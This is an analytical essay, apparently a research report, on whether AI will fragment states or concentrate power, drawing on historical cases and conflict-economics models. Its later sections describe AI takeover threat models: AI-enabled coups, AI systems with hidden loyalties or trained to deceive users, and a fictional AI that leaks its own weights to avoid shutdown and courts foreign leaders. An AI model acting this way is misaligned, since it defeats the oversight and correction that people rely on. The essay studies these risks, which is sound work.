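### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell proposed a rule that writers on AI still use. He thought an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, like tanks, battleships and bombers. Ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, like muskets, longbows and hand grenades. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which almost any country could make. By 1939 only five states could fight a major war, and by 1945 only three. Orwell expected the atomic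 bomb to continue this trend because making it took an enormous industrial effort.

Orwell admitted that the rule had exceptions, and he didn't assume that cheap weapons would have good results. He wrote that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or it might have "plunged us back into barbarism".

He was right that a few states would hold the bomb and would probably avoid using it on each other. He also thought it would leave colonised peoples with even less hope of revolt, but over the next thirty years most of Europe's colonies became independent. Algerian rebels won their war against France even though France tested its first bomb in the middle of it. The United States, Britain and France all built nuclear weapons and remained democracies.

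Orwell's rule is hard to apply because the "dominant" weapon depends on the kind of fight. Nuclear weapons dominated relations between the great powers but were useless for controlling an Algerian village. Anyone applying the rule to AI therefore has to say which fight they mean. A restricted frontier model may be decisive in a contest over a well-defended network, while a $2,000 quadcopter may be decisive in controlling a mountain road. Orwell also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a $2,500 interceptor that brings down a $50,000 drone is one such answer.

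The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* restates the rule in terms of people instead of price. Autocracies could easily supply a small class of armoured horsemen, while guns favoured whoever could field large numbers of ordinary men. The essay also gives other common explanations for democracies' success, such as their ability to raise more tax and change leaders without a civil war.

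For most of history the two versions of the rule gave similar predictions, because cheap weapons were usually ones that many people carried. AI could make the predictions differ, since a force of self-guiding drones might be cheap and need hardly anyone to operate it. Orwell's version would then predict trouble for governments, while the manpower version would predict rulers, in the capital or the provinces, who had little reason to care what their people thought.

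### Stirrups, cannon and printing presses

The historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup led to feudalism. A rider with stirrups could strike with a lance at full speed and stay in the saddle. Horses, armour and training were expensive, so in the eighth century the rulers of the Franks gave land to men who would fight on horseback. Those men became the lords who later ruled much of the European countryside.

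Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in a 1963 review that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable". Armoured cavalry had fought without stirrups for centuries. Stephen Morillo thinks White reversed cause and effect. Good infantry needs a government to drill it, whereas nobles who own horses can train their own sons, so cavalry does best where government is already weak. The dates also fit White's argument poorly. Charlemagne used mounted warriors to build the largest empire western Europe had seen since Rome. Local lords took over its courts and taxes mostly in the tenth century, long after the first grants of land. Morillo's objection also applies to AI. Armed groups may take up drones because a government is weak, and an observer could then mistake the drones for the cause of that weakness.

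Gunpowder has a reputation for centralising power. Geoffrey Parker and other historians argue that cannon, and the thick new fortresses that could resist them, made war so expensive that small lords couldn't compete with states that collected regular taxes. Jeremy Black and other critics answer that a ruler had to be able to tax before he could buy the cannon. Germany had plenty of cannon and still consisted of hundreds of separate territories until Napoleon's time. In Japan, firearms arrived in 1543 during a long civil war, and every side adopted them. One of the warlords, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had united the country by 1590 and confiscated the peasants' weapons in the process.

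Orwell argued that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. This rule can't settle whether AI will fragment states or centralise power, because gunpowder produced both costly cannon and cheap muskets, and AI also ranges from small models that run on a laptop to models that need a data centre only a large company or a state can afford.

Hammond's preferred historical comparison is the printing press. In his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he expects AI to be at least as destabilising as printing, which he says led to civil wars and then to the modern nation state. His main example of such a war, in the opening essay, is the English Civil War. He argues that people learned from cheap print how differently their neighbours thought, and that religious radicals could find each other and organise after press controls collapsed in 1643.

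But the fighting had started in August 1642. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced censorship, in 1641, and in 1643 it tried to bring licensing back. The political crisis freed printers from censorship, and what they printed then made the crisis worse.

There is better evidence that printing helped to divide Christendom. Jared Rubin found in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that a town with a press by 1500 was about 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Hammond's second effect, stronger states, is harder to attribute to printing. In the Foundation for American Innovation series, he describes kingdoms that built armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who then had to do the same. That is also the usual argument about gunpowder, and both technologies spread through Europe in the same centuries, so historians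 can't easily separate their effects.

Cases with the opposite outcome are easy to find. China had printed books long before Europe did and was a single empire for most of the following centuries. The New Atlantis points out that the Catholic Church became more centralised in response to the Reformation, even as Christendom broke up. Hammond himself contrasts the Arab governments that fell after protests organised online with China, whose leaders studied those revolts and tightened their control of the internet. He also cites research showing that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor.

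Even if Hammond is right about both effects, the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which he treats as the point where the new states became stable, came about two centuries after Gutenberg's press. If AI led to a similar sequence, the eventual stability would do little to help people living through the upheaval before it.

### China, 1916–1928

China broke up without any new weapon. In the 1850s the Qing dynasty had let provincial governors raise armies against the Taiping rebels. Officers in these armies picked their own men and stayed with them for years, so soldiers became more loyal to their commander than to the state. Yuan Shikai led the strongest of the later regional armies and became president in 1912. When southern provinces rebelled in 1913, his army crushed them. They rebelled again after he announced in December 1915 that he would become emperor. His army had much the same weapons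 as in 1913, but this time most of his commanders refused to support him. After Yuan died in June 1916, the commanders divided the country.

The main rivals were the Zhili and Anhui cliques, which came out of Yuan's army, the Fengtian clique in Manchuria, and the Nationalist Party in the southern city of Guangzhou. *The Chinese Warlord System*, by the political scientist Hsi-sheng Chi (1969), describes how quickly their forces grew. The general considered the strongest warlord in 1917 had only 20,000 men, while Fengtian had 200,000 after its victory in 1924. The fighting also became more serious. The 1920 war between Anhui and Zhili lasted about four days and killed few people, since most units wanted to preserve their strength. Two years later, some units fought to the last man. The Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* follows the historian Arthur Waldron in stressing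 how intense the warfare of the 1920s was.

Weapons were fairly easy to get. Foreign governments largely ignored the arms embargo they had agreed to in 1919, and one shipment of Italian rifles arrived labelled as toys. An arsenal in Shanxi province made 1,500 rifles a month.

Money was harder to find, which is partly why the warlords kept fighting over a capital that governed very little. Whoever held Beijing got diplomatic recognition, customs revenue and easier foreign loans, according to 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (China)*. The Anhui leader, Duan Qirui, borrowed 120 million yuan from Japan between March and October 1918. Other warlords taxed trade, sold opium rights or printed banknotes. Local rulers taxed one shipload of paper on the Yangtze eleven times, for a total of 160% of its value.

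Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. *Warlords against Warlordism* (2008) notes that most textbooks treat these civil wars only briefly. The fighting probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Famine killed about half a million people in 1920 and 1921, and millions more from 1928. Drought started both famines, but armies also seized trains and taxed food.

The Nationalists marched north in 1926 with Soviet help, and in December 1928 the ruler of Manchuria accepted their government. Chi considers China's reunification at that point incomplete, because the Nationalists had made deals with many warlords and still depended on them. In 1930 several of these warlords fought the government in a war that killed or wounded roughly 300,000 soldiers. In Chi's view, the Communists finally ended warlordism in 1949 and 1950.

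In the invented country, a defecting general could matter more than cheap drones. Suppose the commander of the contested region joins the movement, bringing forces that cost $500 million a year, and replaces the capital's funding with local taxes. The government then has $9.5 billion a year against the movement's $600 million, so its advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 16 to 1. For AI to have the same effect, it would have to make the movement's original budget about six times as effective without helping the government at all.

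### Somalia after 1991

President Mohamed Siad Barre, who had ruled Somalia since a coup in 1969, fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991 as rebels took the city. The rebels there soon split between two leaders, Mohamed Farah Aidid and Ali Mahdi Mohamed, and human rights investigators estimated that four months of fighting between their factions killed about 14,000 people. Elsewhere, clan militias took whatever territory they could hold.

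Cold War patrons had supplied most of the weapons. The Soviet Union armed Somalia until 1977, the United States and Italy helped it afterwards, and Ethiopia backed the rebels. When the army dissolved, its arsenals went to the militias or the market. The militias paid their men with looted food aid, tolls at roadblocks, and fees from ports and airstrips. Famine and disease killed perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 people in the first two years. American and UN troops came to protect the aid from December 1992, but the Americans left in 1994 and the last UN troops in 1995, without restoring a government.

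Somaliland, in the north, emerged from the same collapsed state with just as many loose weapons, but clan elders there negotiated a settlement at a series of conferences. The new administration funded itself largely from duties at the port of Berbera and has governed ever since, although most countries don't recognise it. Loose weapons alone therefore can't explain why the south stayed at war.

The collapse in the south did not end cleanly either. Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, with African Union troops helping to protect it from the jihadist group al-Shabaab. In 2022 the US Treasury put al-Shabaab's income at about $100 million a year, the same amount the invented movement spends. The Somali government's own revenue that year, before foreign aid, was only about $260 million, less than three times as much. A movement of that size can threaten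 a state as poor as Somalia without AI.

### The Soviet breakup and its weapons

Orwell expected two or three nuclear super-states to divide the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that in 1945 he could foresee no better than anyone else what would happen if one of them collapsed.

The Soviet collapse began with a failed takeover. In August 1991 a group of ministers and security chiefs tried to seize power in Moscow to hold the country together, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered. By the end of December, the Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries.

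Most of these countries kept their Soviet-era borders and parliaments, so they already had governments at independence. Wars still broke out in Tajikistan, Moldova, Georgia, Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and had probably killed more than 100,000 people by 1997. Soviet depots supplied much of the weaponry. In Chechnya, separatists took tens of thousands of firearms and dozens of tanks as Russian troops withdrew in 1992. Money came from smuggling, oil and foreign backers, including Russia. Some of the wars ended in truces that left local rulers in place, and Transnistria still governs itself outside Moldova's control.

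By contrast, there is no confirmed case of a Soviet nuclear warhead reaching an armed group. When the Soviet Union dissolved, more than 3,000 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and thousands of smaller ones were spread more widely. Russian forces had brought all the smaller ones back to Russia by May 1992, and the three countries had given up the long-range ones by the end of 1996.

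Several things made this possible. A special branch of the defence ministry guarded the warheads, and its officers still took orders from Moscow. The missiles needed launch codes that the new governments didn't have. The warheads needed regular maintenance, which depended on factories in Russia. Ukraine claimed administrative control over the missiles on its soil, but keeping them would have been expensive and lost it foreign support. The United States offered to pay for dismantling, starting with $400 million in 1991, and Ukraine received reactor fuel and promises about its security in return for giving them up.

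Nuclear material was less secure than finished weapons. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a laboratory near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took a little at a time, so each theft fell within the losses the laboratory's accounts allowed, and police caught him more or less by accident.

An AI model would be even harder to keep track of. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check wouldn't reveal the copying as it would reveal a missing warhead. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A copy doesn't decay or need a factory in Russia to service it. If a state or company with a secret frontier model fell apart, a few unpaid engineers could spread the model further than Smirnov could have spread his uranium.

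The chips are more like the warheads. Inspectors can count them, and owners eventually need replacements from a few manufacturers. Anyone planning for such a collapse would do better to secure the hardware quickly, and to encrypt the model beforehand so that a copied file is useless without a key held elsewhere.

### A company that ruled a country

Suleyman's example of concentrated power, the East India Company, began as a group of London merchants in 1600. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with help from some of his own commanders and bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It used the revenue to hire soldiers, most of them Indian, and by 1803 it had about 200,000.

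The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, when the empire was near its greatest extent, and lost so badly that it had to apologise and pay a fine. By 1757, when the Company used force again and won, the empire had broken into regional states that fought one another. Both sides had muskets and cannon in each war. The empire's weakness mattered more than anything the Company had invented. The Company took advantage of fragmentation that others had begun, then reversed much of it by conquest.

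The British state absorbed the Company slowly. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people, and perhaps several times that, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and imposed some supervision, then set up a government board to oversee it in 1784. In 1857 a large part of the Company's Indian army mutinied. Britain put down the rebellion and took over the Company's territory the following year.

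A modern AI company has no such army, and its data centres are usually in countries whose police can enter them. The risk is greater where a weak government already depends on a foreign supplier, which would be accountable to a parliament abroad or possibly to none.

### How often states collapse

Famous collapses are a poor sample because countries that nearly collapsed but survived get less attention. A base rate, the frequency of an event across all comparable cases, corrects for this.

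The State Failure Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics, found fewer than 20 state failures between 1955 and 1998 among countries with more than half a million people (*Phase III Findings*, 2000). It used a narrow definition, in which a state fails when central authority collapses for several years. If there were about 130 such countries in an average year, the period covers roughly 5,700 country-years. Nineteen collapses would then be a rate of 0.33% a year, or about a 3% chance for a typical country over a decade.

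This rate covers only the most extreme degree of fragmentation. States lose control of their periphery much more often. The task force also used a broader definition that added ethnic wars, revolutionary wars, mass killings and sudden moves away from democracy, and counted well over 100 episodes. That figure can't be used as a rate of fragmentation because it includes seizures of power in countries that stayed whole.

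The 3% figure also fits few countries well. The task force found higher risk where infant mortality was high and foreign trade was low, so 3% is far too high for Norway and too low for a poor country with an insurgency. Collapses also come in clusters, as they did in the early 1990s when Cold War patrons stopped their funding.

AI's effect on the rate would be hard to detect. At the old rate, two or three of today's roughly 160 countries of that size would collapse in five years. At twice that rate, about five would, and chance alone could easily account for the difference. Investigators would learn more from studying how each collapse happened than from waiting for the total to rise.

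### What has no precedent

Every ruler in these cases depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to obey. Yuan lost China when his commanders wouldn't back him, the Moscow plotters failed when a KGB unit did not move, and the Company lost India after its own soldiers mutinied. No historical case can show what happens when machines do most of the work of soldiers and police. Present-day drones can't either, because they still need crews.

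Replacing officers with machines could help a local warlord as well as a group attempting a coup. Chinese warlords constantly lost officers to rivals who bribed them. A machine can't take a bribe, although a rival might hack it or its supplier might be able to switch it off.

The other large difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Rebels who obtain a model can run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas rebels in the past had to capture or buy each additional rifle. Printing is the closest parallel, since anyone with a press could reproduce a pamphlet. But a pamphlet had no effect until somebody read it and acted, while an AI agent can do some of the acting itself.

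None of these technologies could take power for itself. The closest precedent for a takeover by an AI system is probably an army that overthrew the rulers it served, as the Mamluks, who began as enslaved soldiers, did in Egypt in 1250. Rivals could bribe the Mamluks, outlive them or turn them against one another, but it isn't clear that any of this would work on an AI system.

| Case | What happened | What it implies for AI | Main difference from AI |
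|---|---|---|---|
| Stirrup | Cavalry served Charlemagne's empire and the lords who later divided it | Weak government may explain the spread of a weapon, instead of the reverse | Mounted warriors took years to train |
| Gunpowder | Japan united, while Germany stayed divided | Cheap and costly forms of one technology can favour different sides | Guns needed many people to use them |
| Printing | Religious division, then stronger states over about two centuries | Early disorder doesn't rule out later consolidation | A pamphlet can't act |
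| Atomic bomb | A few states held it, but colonies still won independence | A weapon can dominate one kind of conflict and be useless in another | Bombs are very hard to make |
| China, 1916–1928 | Army commanders divided the country | Defection can matter more than new weapons | Warlords depended on officers whom rivals could bribe |
| Somalia after 1991 | Militias took over the south, while Somaliland built a government | Local settlements and revenue matter as well as access to weapons | Captured weapons run out or wear out |
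| Soviet breakup | Guns spread, but Moscow kept control of the warheads | Chips may be easier to secure than models | Nobody can copy a warhead |
| East India Company | A company conquered territory from a weakened empire, and a state later absorbed it | Companies are most dangerous where governments are already weak | The Company needed about 200,000 soldiers |

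## Whether divided control would last

Some divided countries return to one ruler within a few decades, as China did by 1950, while others stay divided for centuries, as Germany did. Reconsolidation, as this return is called, matters when judging a fragmentation scenario because a country that breaks up and then falls to a single warlord ends up close to a takeover. Economists have built simple models of when reconsolidation happens.

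### Producing or fighting

Jack Hirshleifer set out the best-known model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). By anarchy he meant a situation in which rivals hold resources by force and no authority stands above them, which he thought could be fairly orderly. His examples, in a later reprint, include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush. He contrasted anarchy with "amorphy", in which nobody defends territory because the resources move around, as fish do in the open sea. A militia that taxes a valley fits Hirshleifer's anarchy, while hackers who rob banks in ten countries are closer to amorphy.

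Each rival divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. The fighting then settles who gets what:

share₁ / share₂ = (effort₁ / effort₂)^*m*

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness. If one side doubles its fighting effort, the ratio of its share to its rival's is multiplied by about 1.4 when *m* is 0.5, by 2 when *m* is 1, and by 8 when *m* is 3. The same formula can give each side's chance of winning everything. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, treats the two readings as equivalent for rivals who are indifferent to risk.

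In the invented country, the government had $500 million a year to spend on the contested region, and the movement had $100 million. Suppose the movement has since begun taxing local trade and now spends $300 million a year, so the ratio of their strengths is 5 to 3. The government then holds about 56% of the region if *m* is 0.5, 62.5% if *m* is 1 and 82% if *m* is 3.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and if the rivals' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive.

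The two conditions are connected, because high decisiveness also makes everyone poorer. Skaperdas's equations imply that two equally matched rivals each put *m*/(1 + *m*) of their resources into fighting, which is a third when *m* is 0.5, half when *m* is 1 and three-quarters when *m* is 3. If people needed 30% of those resources to live on, the rivals could carry on at an *m* of 1 but not at 3. The share that goes to fighting also rises with the number of rivals. At an *m* of 1, it is half with two equal rivals and four-fifths with five, so a country split among many militias may run out of food before anyone wins.

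The richer side doesn't always win. In Skaperdas's model, the less productive side tends to arm more because it gives up less output by doing so. If the government's land were twice as productive as the movement's and *m* were 1, the movement would choose about 1.4 times as many arms and get 59% of the total output. Skaperdas warns against taking this result too literally, since extra resources do bring extra power under more general assumptions. But it helps to explain how poor rebels can hold out against a rich government.

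### How a small lead grows

Now suppose the fight happens every year instead of once, and the formula applies each time. The region yields $800 million a year for fighting. Each side collects the part its own territory yields and spends all of it on the next year's fighting, so a side that gains land can afford more force.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Government's share, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
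| 0.5 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

When *m* is 0.5, the government's lead shrinks until the two sides are nearly equal. When *m* is 3, the movement is finished by the second year. The dividing line in this simple version is 1. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests above that line "rich-rewarding" and those below it "poor-rewarding".

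Real wars rarely run so smoothly, partly because weaker rivals can join forces. Suppose the government, with a strength of 5, faces two movements with strengths of 3 each, and *m* is 3. The government gets 70% if all three fight separately, but only 37% if the movements combine. Chinese warlords repeatedly allied against whichever clique was ahead. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AI companies merge when a rival pulls ahead. An alliance can save the weaker side, but if it becomes permanent, it also leaves fewer rivals.

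### What AI would do to decisiveness

Skaperdas suggests that the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War made fighting more decisive than medieval feudal levies had, and that such changes affect the size of political units. AI could make fighting more or less decisive.

The ability to copy an attack would probably make it easier for one faction to turn an early victory into control of the whole country. A commander who takes one town by surprise usually has to start again at the next, but a successful cyberattack may work on every office that runs the same software. Speed has a similar effect because it leaves opponents less time to adapt. Myanmar's army had more than a year to buy drones and jammers after the rebels' first victories, and it might not have recovered if the rebels had been able to exploit their advantage within a week.

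The most extreme claim about decisiveness is the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Its supporters think that progress will compound once AI does most AI research. Whoever reaches that point first, even by a small margin, would then gain a lasting, growing lead and could easily disable its opponents' defences. Compounding progress changes how fast a lead grows rather than *m*, but the result is much the same.

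The doctrine depends on the leader's progress speeding up while everyone else's doesn't. On AISI's February trend, an actor seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long as those the frontier model can complete. If task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months for both, the ratio stays at 36%. If the leader's doubling time halves and the follower's stays the same, the ratio drops to about 6% within a year. A stolen or published copy of the leader's model would close most of that gap at once. This makes the doctrine more convincing for rival developers with good security than for a militia that has always depended on copies.

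Cheap defence lowers decisiveness. If a $2,500 interceptor stops a $50,000 drone, a side with more drones gains little ground from them. Dispersal also lowers decisiveness, since a movement whose 70 chips sit in nine servers in different villages can lose one village without losing its AI. Shared access to open-weight models mainly narrows the gap in strength between the two sides. If the ratio of the government's strength to the movement's fell from 5:3 to 11:10, the government's share at an *m* of 3 would fall from 82% to 57%.

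AI that strengthened both sides equally could still change the outcome, depending on how the outcome is calculated from their efforts. The ratio version gives the same result for efforts of 10 to 6 as for 5 to 3. Another version, also due to Hirshleifer, uses the difference between the efforts. If it gives the government 62.5% at 5 to 3, it gives about 73.5% at 10 to 6, because the gap has doubled. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that conflicts in this difference version can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. Submission is hard to produce in the ratio version, because a side that makes no effort gets nothing, while one that makes even a tiny effort gets something.

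Two sides with powerful AI have never fought a war from which *m* could be estimated, and *m* probably varies with what is being fought over. Fights over networks run from a single centre seem far more decisive than fights over mountain villages. A government could therefore win control of the region's computers and still be unable to collect taxes in its valleys.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

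Hirshleifer considered anarchy fragile. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009), a survey sympathetic to the idea of order without government, describes several economists who disagree.

Kevin Dowd objected that Hirshleifer had left out a peaceful possibility, in which rivals develop customs and judges because they gain from dealing with each other repeatedly. In the sixteenth century, for example, the English and Scots constantly raided each other across their border, but they also shared a law for cross-border murder and theft. An official from each country chose six jurors from the other. Jurors judged complaints from the opposite country, so if they cheated, they could expect their own country's complaints to be treated the same way.

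In Hirshleifer's model, winners can use what they capture to fight. Herschel Grossman, Minseong Kim and Juan Mendoza instead assume that people fight with their own time and effort, which nobody can take from them. Anarchy can then last even without strongly diminishing returns. This result may not hold with AI. A captured farmer can withhold effort, but a captor might be able to fight with a captured data centre if its owner hadn't locked it. The more that fighting depends on machines, the closer a conflict comes to Hirshleifer's assumption.

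Kjell Hausken's reply has the same weakness. He modelled groups whose members would rather let others do the fighting, and found that this free-riding keeps violence down. Drones don't free-ride, so a group that fought with them would lose this restraint.

### Why rivals who could share might fight

War is destructive, so two rivals can usually both do better by dividing territory according to their strength than by fighting over it. Skaperdas uses a simple example to show why they may fight anyway. Two states contest 100 units of output in each of two periods and spend 20 each on arms. If they split the output, each keeps 30. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and each state can expect to keep 20 on average after arms spending, so peace is better in the first period. But the loser disappears, and the winner gets all 100 units in the second period with no need to arm. Since each state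 has an even chance of winning, fighting gives it an expected 50 units in the second period, compared with 30 under peace. War is therefore the better choice for any ruler who values the second period more than half as much as the first.

The example depends on victory being final. Most conquerors had to worry about revolts and heirs, which made victory less valuable. If AI let a winner achieve lock-in, an arrangement of power that its opponents can no longer undo, victory would be worth much more. A ruler who expected to fall further behind each month would also have a reason to attack early.

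Rivals can keep arming under a truce. In a related example of Skaperdas's, they arm more heavily under a settlement than in war, because there is more to bargain over and a bigger arsenal wins a bigger share. With $800 million a year at stake and an *m* of 1, each side would spend $200 million on arms under a truce, compared with $160 million in a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Both are still better off with the truce. Norms that give threats less weight in negotiations reduce the spending, even when no authority can enforce them.

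### How order might return

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains how a single ruler could emerge without anyone wanting to govern well. It compares roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and taxes. Suppose a valley would produce $100 million a year untaxed, and output falls by $1 million for every percentage point of tax. If roving bandits take everything, people soon stop planting. A stationary bandit does best with a 50% tax, which brings in $25 million every year. He also has a reason to keep other bandits out and repair the roads, since he gets half of whatever that adds. People may prefer him to roving bandits, and he becomes a government.

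But a settled ruler's income also attracts competitors. Skaperdas and Kai Konrad argue that competition between would-be rulers can use up everything that order was supposed to gain. A warlord who expects to lose his valley next year has little reason to leave the farmers any seed. The eleven taxes on one shipload of paper on the Yangtze look more like roving banditry than what Olson's patient ruler would do. Olson also assumes that the bandit lives off other people's work. A ruler who lived off a data centre or a foreign patron would need only to protect the data centre or please the patron.

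Robert Nozick described a gentler route in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People without a state hire agencies to protect them. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agency that usually wins attracts the other's clients, and in time one agency dominates the area. It then forbids its remaining competitors from using methods it considers risky and compensates their clients by protecting them too, which makes it a minimal state. A city protected by private guards, as in Hammond's scenario, could in principle end up with a government this way.

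David Friedman thinks a market for protection could stay divided among competing agencies, because they can settle disputes through separate agreements with one another. He compares these agreements to grocery stores' contracts with their suppliers, which don't turn the stores into a cartel. Tyler Cowen replies that grocers don't sell force, and that agencies able to cooperate over disputes could also cooperate against their customers.

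Medieval Iceland offers some evidence for both sides of the debate over whether divided control can last. People there could choose which chieftain to follow without moving house, and Powell and Stringham report that these institutions lasted more than 300 years. But by the thirteenth century a few families had gained control of most of the chieftaincies. They fought a long civil war, which ended when Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler in the 1260s.

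### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each side as one person who cares only about material gain. Skaperdas admits that his approach leaves out legitimacy and ideology, although they seem to matter in practice. A ruler whom people accept can hold a town with a few police officers, while a hated one needs a garrison, so the same $100 million buys them very different amounts of control. The models also leave out commanders who change sides and, mostly, foreign powers. These omissions matter most when fragmentation leads to centralised takeover, or the reverse.

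Fragmentation can create demand for a strong ruler. By 2006, rival militias had controlled Mogadishu for 15 years, and many traders and residents backed a group of Islamic courts that promised security. That June the courts drove the warlords out of the city, and they soon controlled much of southern Somalia. Powell and Stringham say that fighting in Somalia after 1995 flared up only when outsiders tried to impose a government. The courts' campaign doesn't fit that claim well, because Somalis were building their own authority, although the United States had been paying some of the warlords. In December Ethiopia invaded and broke up the courts' administration. One of the courts' militias, al-Shabaab, survived and is still fighting.

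A failed coup can fragment a state by splitting its armed forces. In July 1936 Spanish generals tried to seize the whole country. They failed in Madrid and Barcelona but won elsewhere, and soldiers and police divided between the two sides. Spain remained partitioned for almost three years. The government began with the capital, most of the industry and the gold reserves, which would have been enough to win in the reinvestment example. It lost, partly because Germany and Italy supplied the rebels more reliably than the Soviet Union supplied the government. General Franco then ruled all of Spain until 1975. An AI-assisted coup that succeeded only in part could also divide a country, and two drone forces might be harder to reunite than two groups of officers who had trained together.

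A successful takeover may not last. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won a race to superintelligence might not remain stable internally. Sudan's generals stayed united for only about 18 months after their coup.

Outside powers can also keep a country divided by supplying whichever side is losing. In 2019 Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the capital, with support from the United Arab Emirates and Russian mercenaries. Turkey sent drones to the government there, and by June 2020 Haftar's forces had retreated. Neither side could defeat the other, and Libya still had two governments years later. Germany's division lasted after 1648 partly because France and Sweden had guaranteed the peace settlement, which gave them grounds to oppose an emperor who tried to unite the country.

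How much outside supply it takes to preserve a division depends on decisiveness. At an *m* of 3, the movement in the invented country would hold only 1% of the region in the second year. If foreign patrons gave each side $500 million a year from then on, the movement would survive with about 9%. If they gave each side $1 billion a year, more than the whole region yields, the government's share would fall from 82% to 75%, then 71%, and slowly towards half. If only the movement had a patron, even $300 million a year would eventually give it most of the region. Outside help therefore preserves a division only if it is large and roughly balanced. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, reach a compatible result from a different model, in which one state tends to dominate when outsiders have little influence. They expect such a state to tax too heavily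 and, if it falls, to lose power to fanatical bands that care only about power.

Giving both sides of a conflict the same AI system may put both under its control. In the AI Futures Project scenario, an American AI system with its own goals faces shutdown. It leaks its weights so that any government, company or criminal group can run it, and it offers foreign leaders help against American domination. It expects to keep its goals wherever it runs. If every warlord in a broken country relied on copies of such a system, the copies worked together, and none of the warlords could switch their copies off, an AI system would already have taken over, even though the country would still look divided on a map.

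## Which outcome is more likely

Models of divided control start with a country that has already broken up. Whether AI is more likely to cause a country to break up or to cause a takeover depends mainly on who gets the best systems, how quickly governments respond and which countries a forecaster counts.

### The case for concentration

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on people who can refuse to obey, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, a level far beyond the systems of 2025.

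One danger is that AI workers will be loyal to a leader instead of the law. In an example from the report, an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, some robots carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Davidson and colleagues expect public scrutiny to make this less likely. But leaders benefit from having loyal machines, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

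An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI did most of the company's research and few people were watching. These systems could then pass the loyalty on to the systems they built, including some for the army. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, though Davidson and colleagues call this deception basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, so the danger depends partly on whether outside auditors can keep up with the developer.

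Even if armies never used such systems, a few executives or officials could have access to much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer developers to stay at the frontier as costs rise, governments merge projects and AI speeds up research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress. If so, a four-month lag, which is near the low end for open-weight models today, would mean a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

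The report also gives reasons why the number of developers might grow. In one dataset, only four groups trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. Catching up may be getting easier, thieves may copy models, and profits may attract new companies. Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons weaker than their reasons for expecting the number to fall, though that fall is a forecast and the number had so far risen.

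A company could control the best AI without controlling an army. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson says that an army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which contractors might check for obvious flaws. A company might be unable to make all of them loyal to itself. But it might not need to, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

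Faster growth could concentrate power without any plot. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If two economies follow the same exponential path and one is a year ahead, the ratio between them never changes. If growth itself keeps speeding up, the ratio rises. In their example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead:

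leader's size / follower's size = e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1)

The leader is about 20 times larger than the follower when *t* is 1 and about 150 times larger when *t* is 2, even though the follower will be just as capable one unit of time later.

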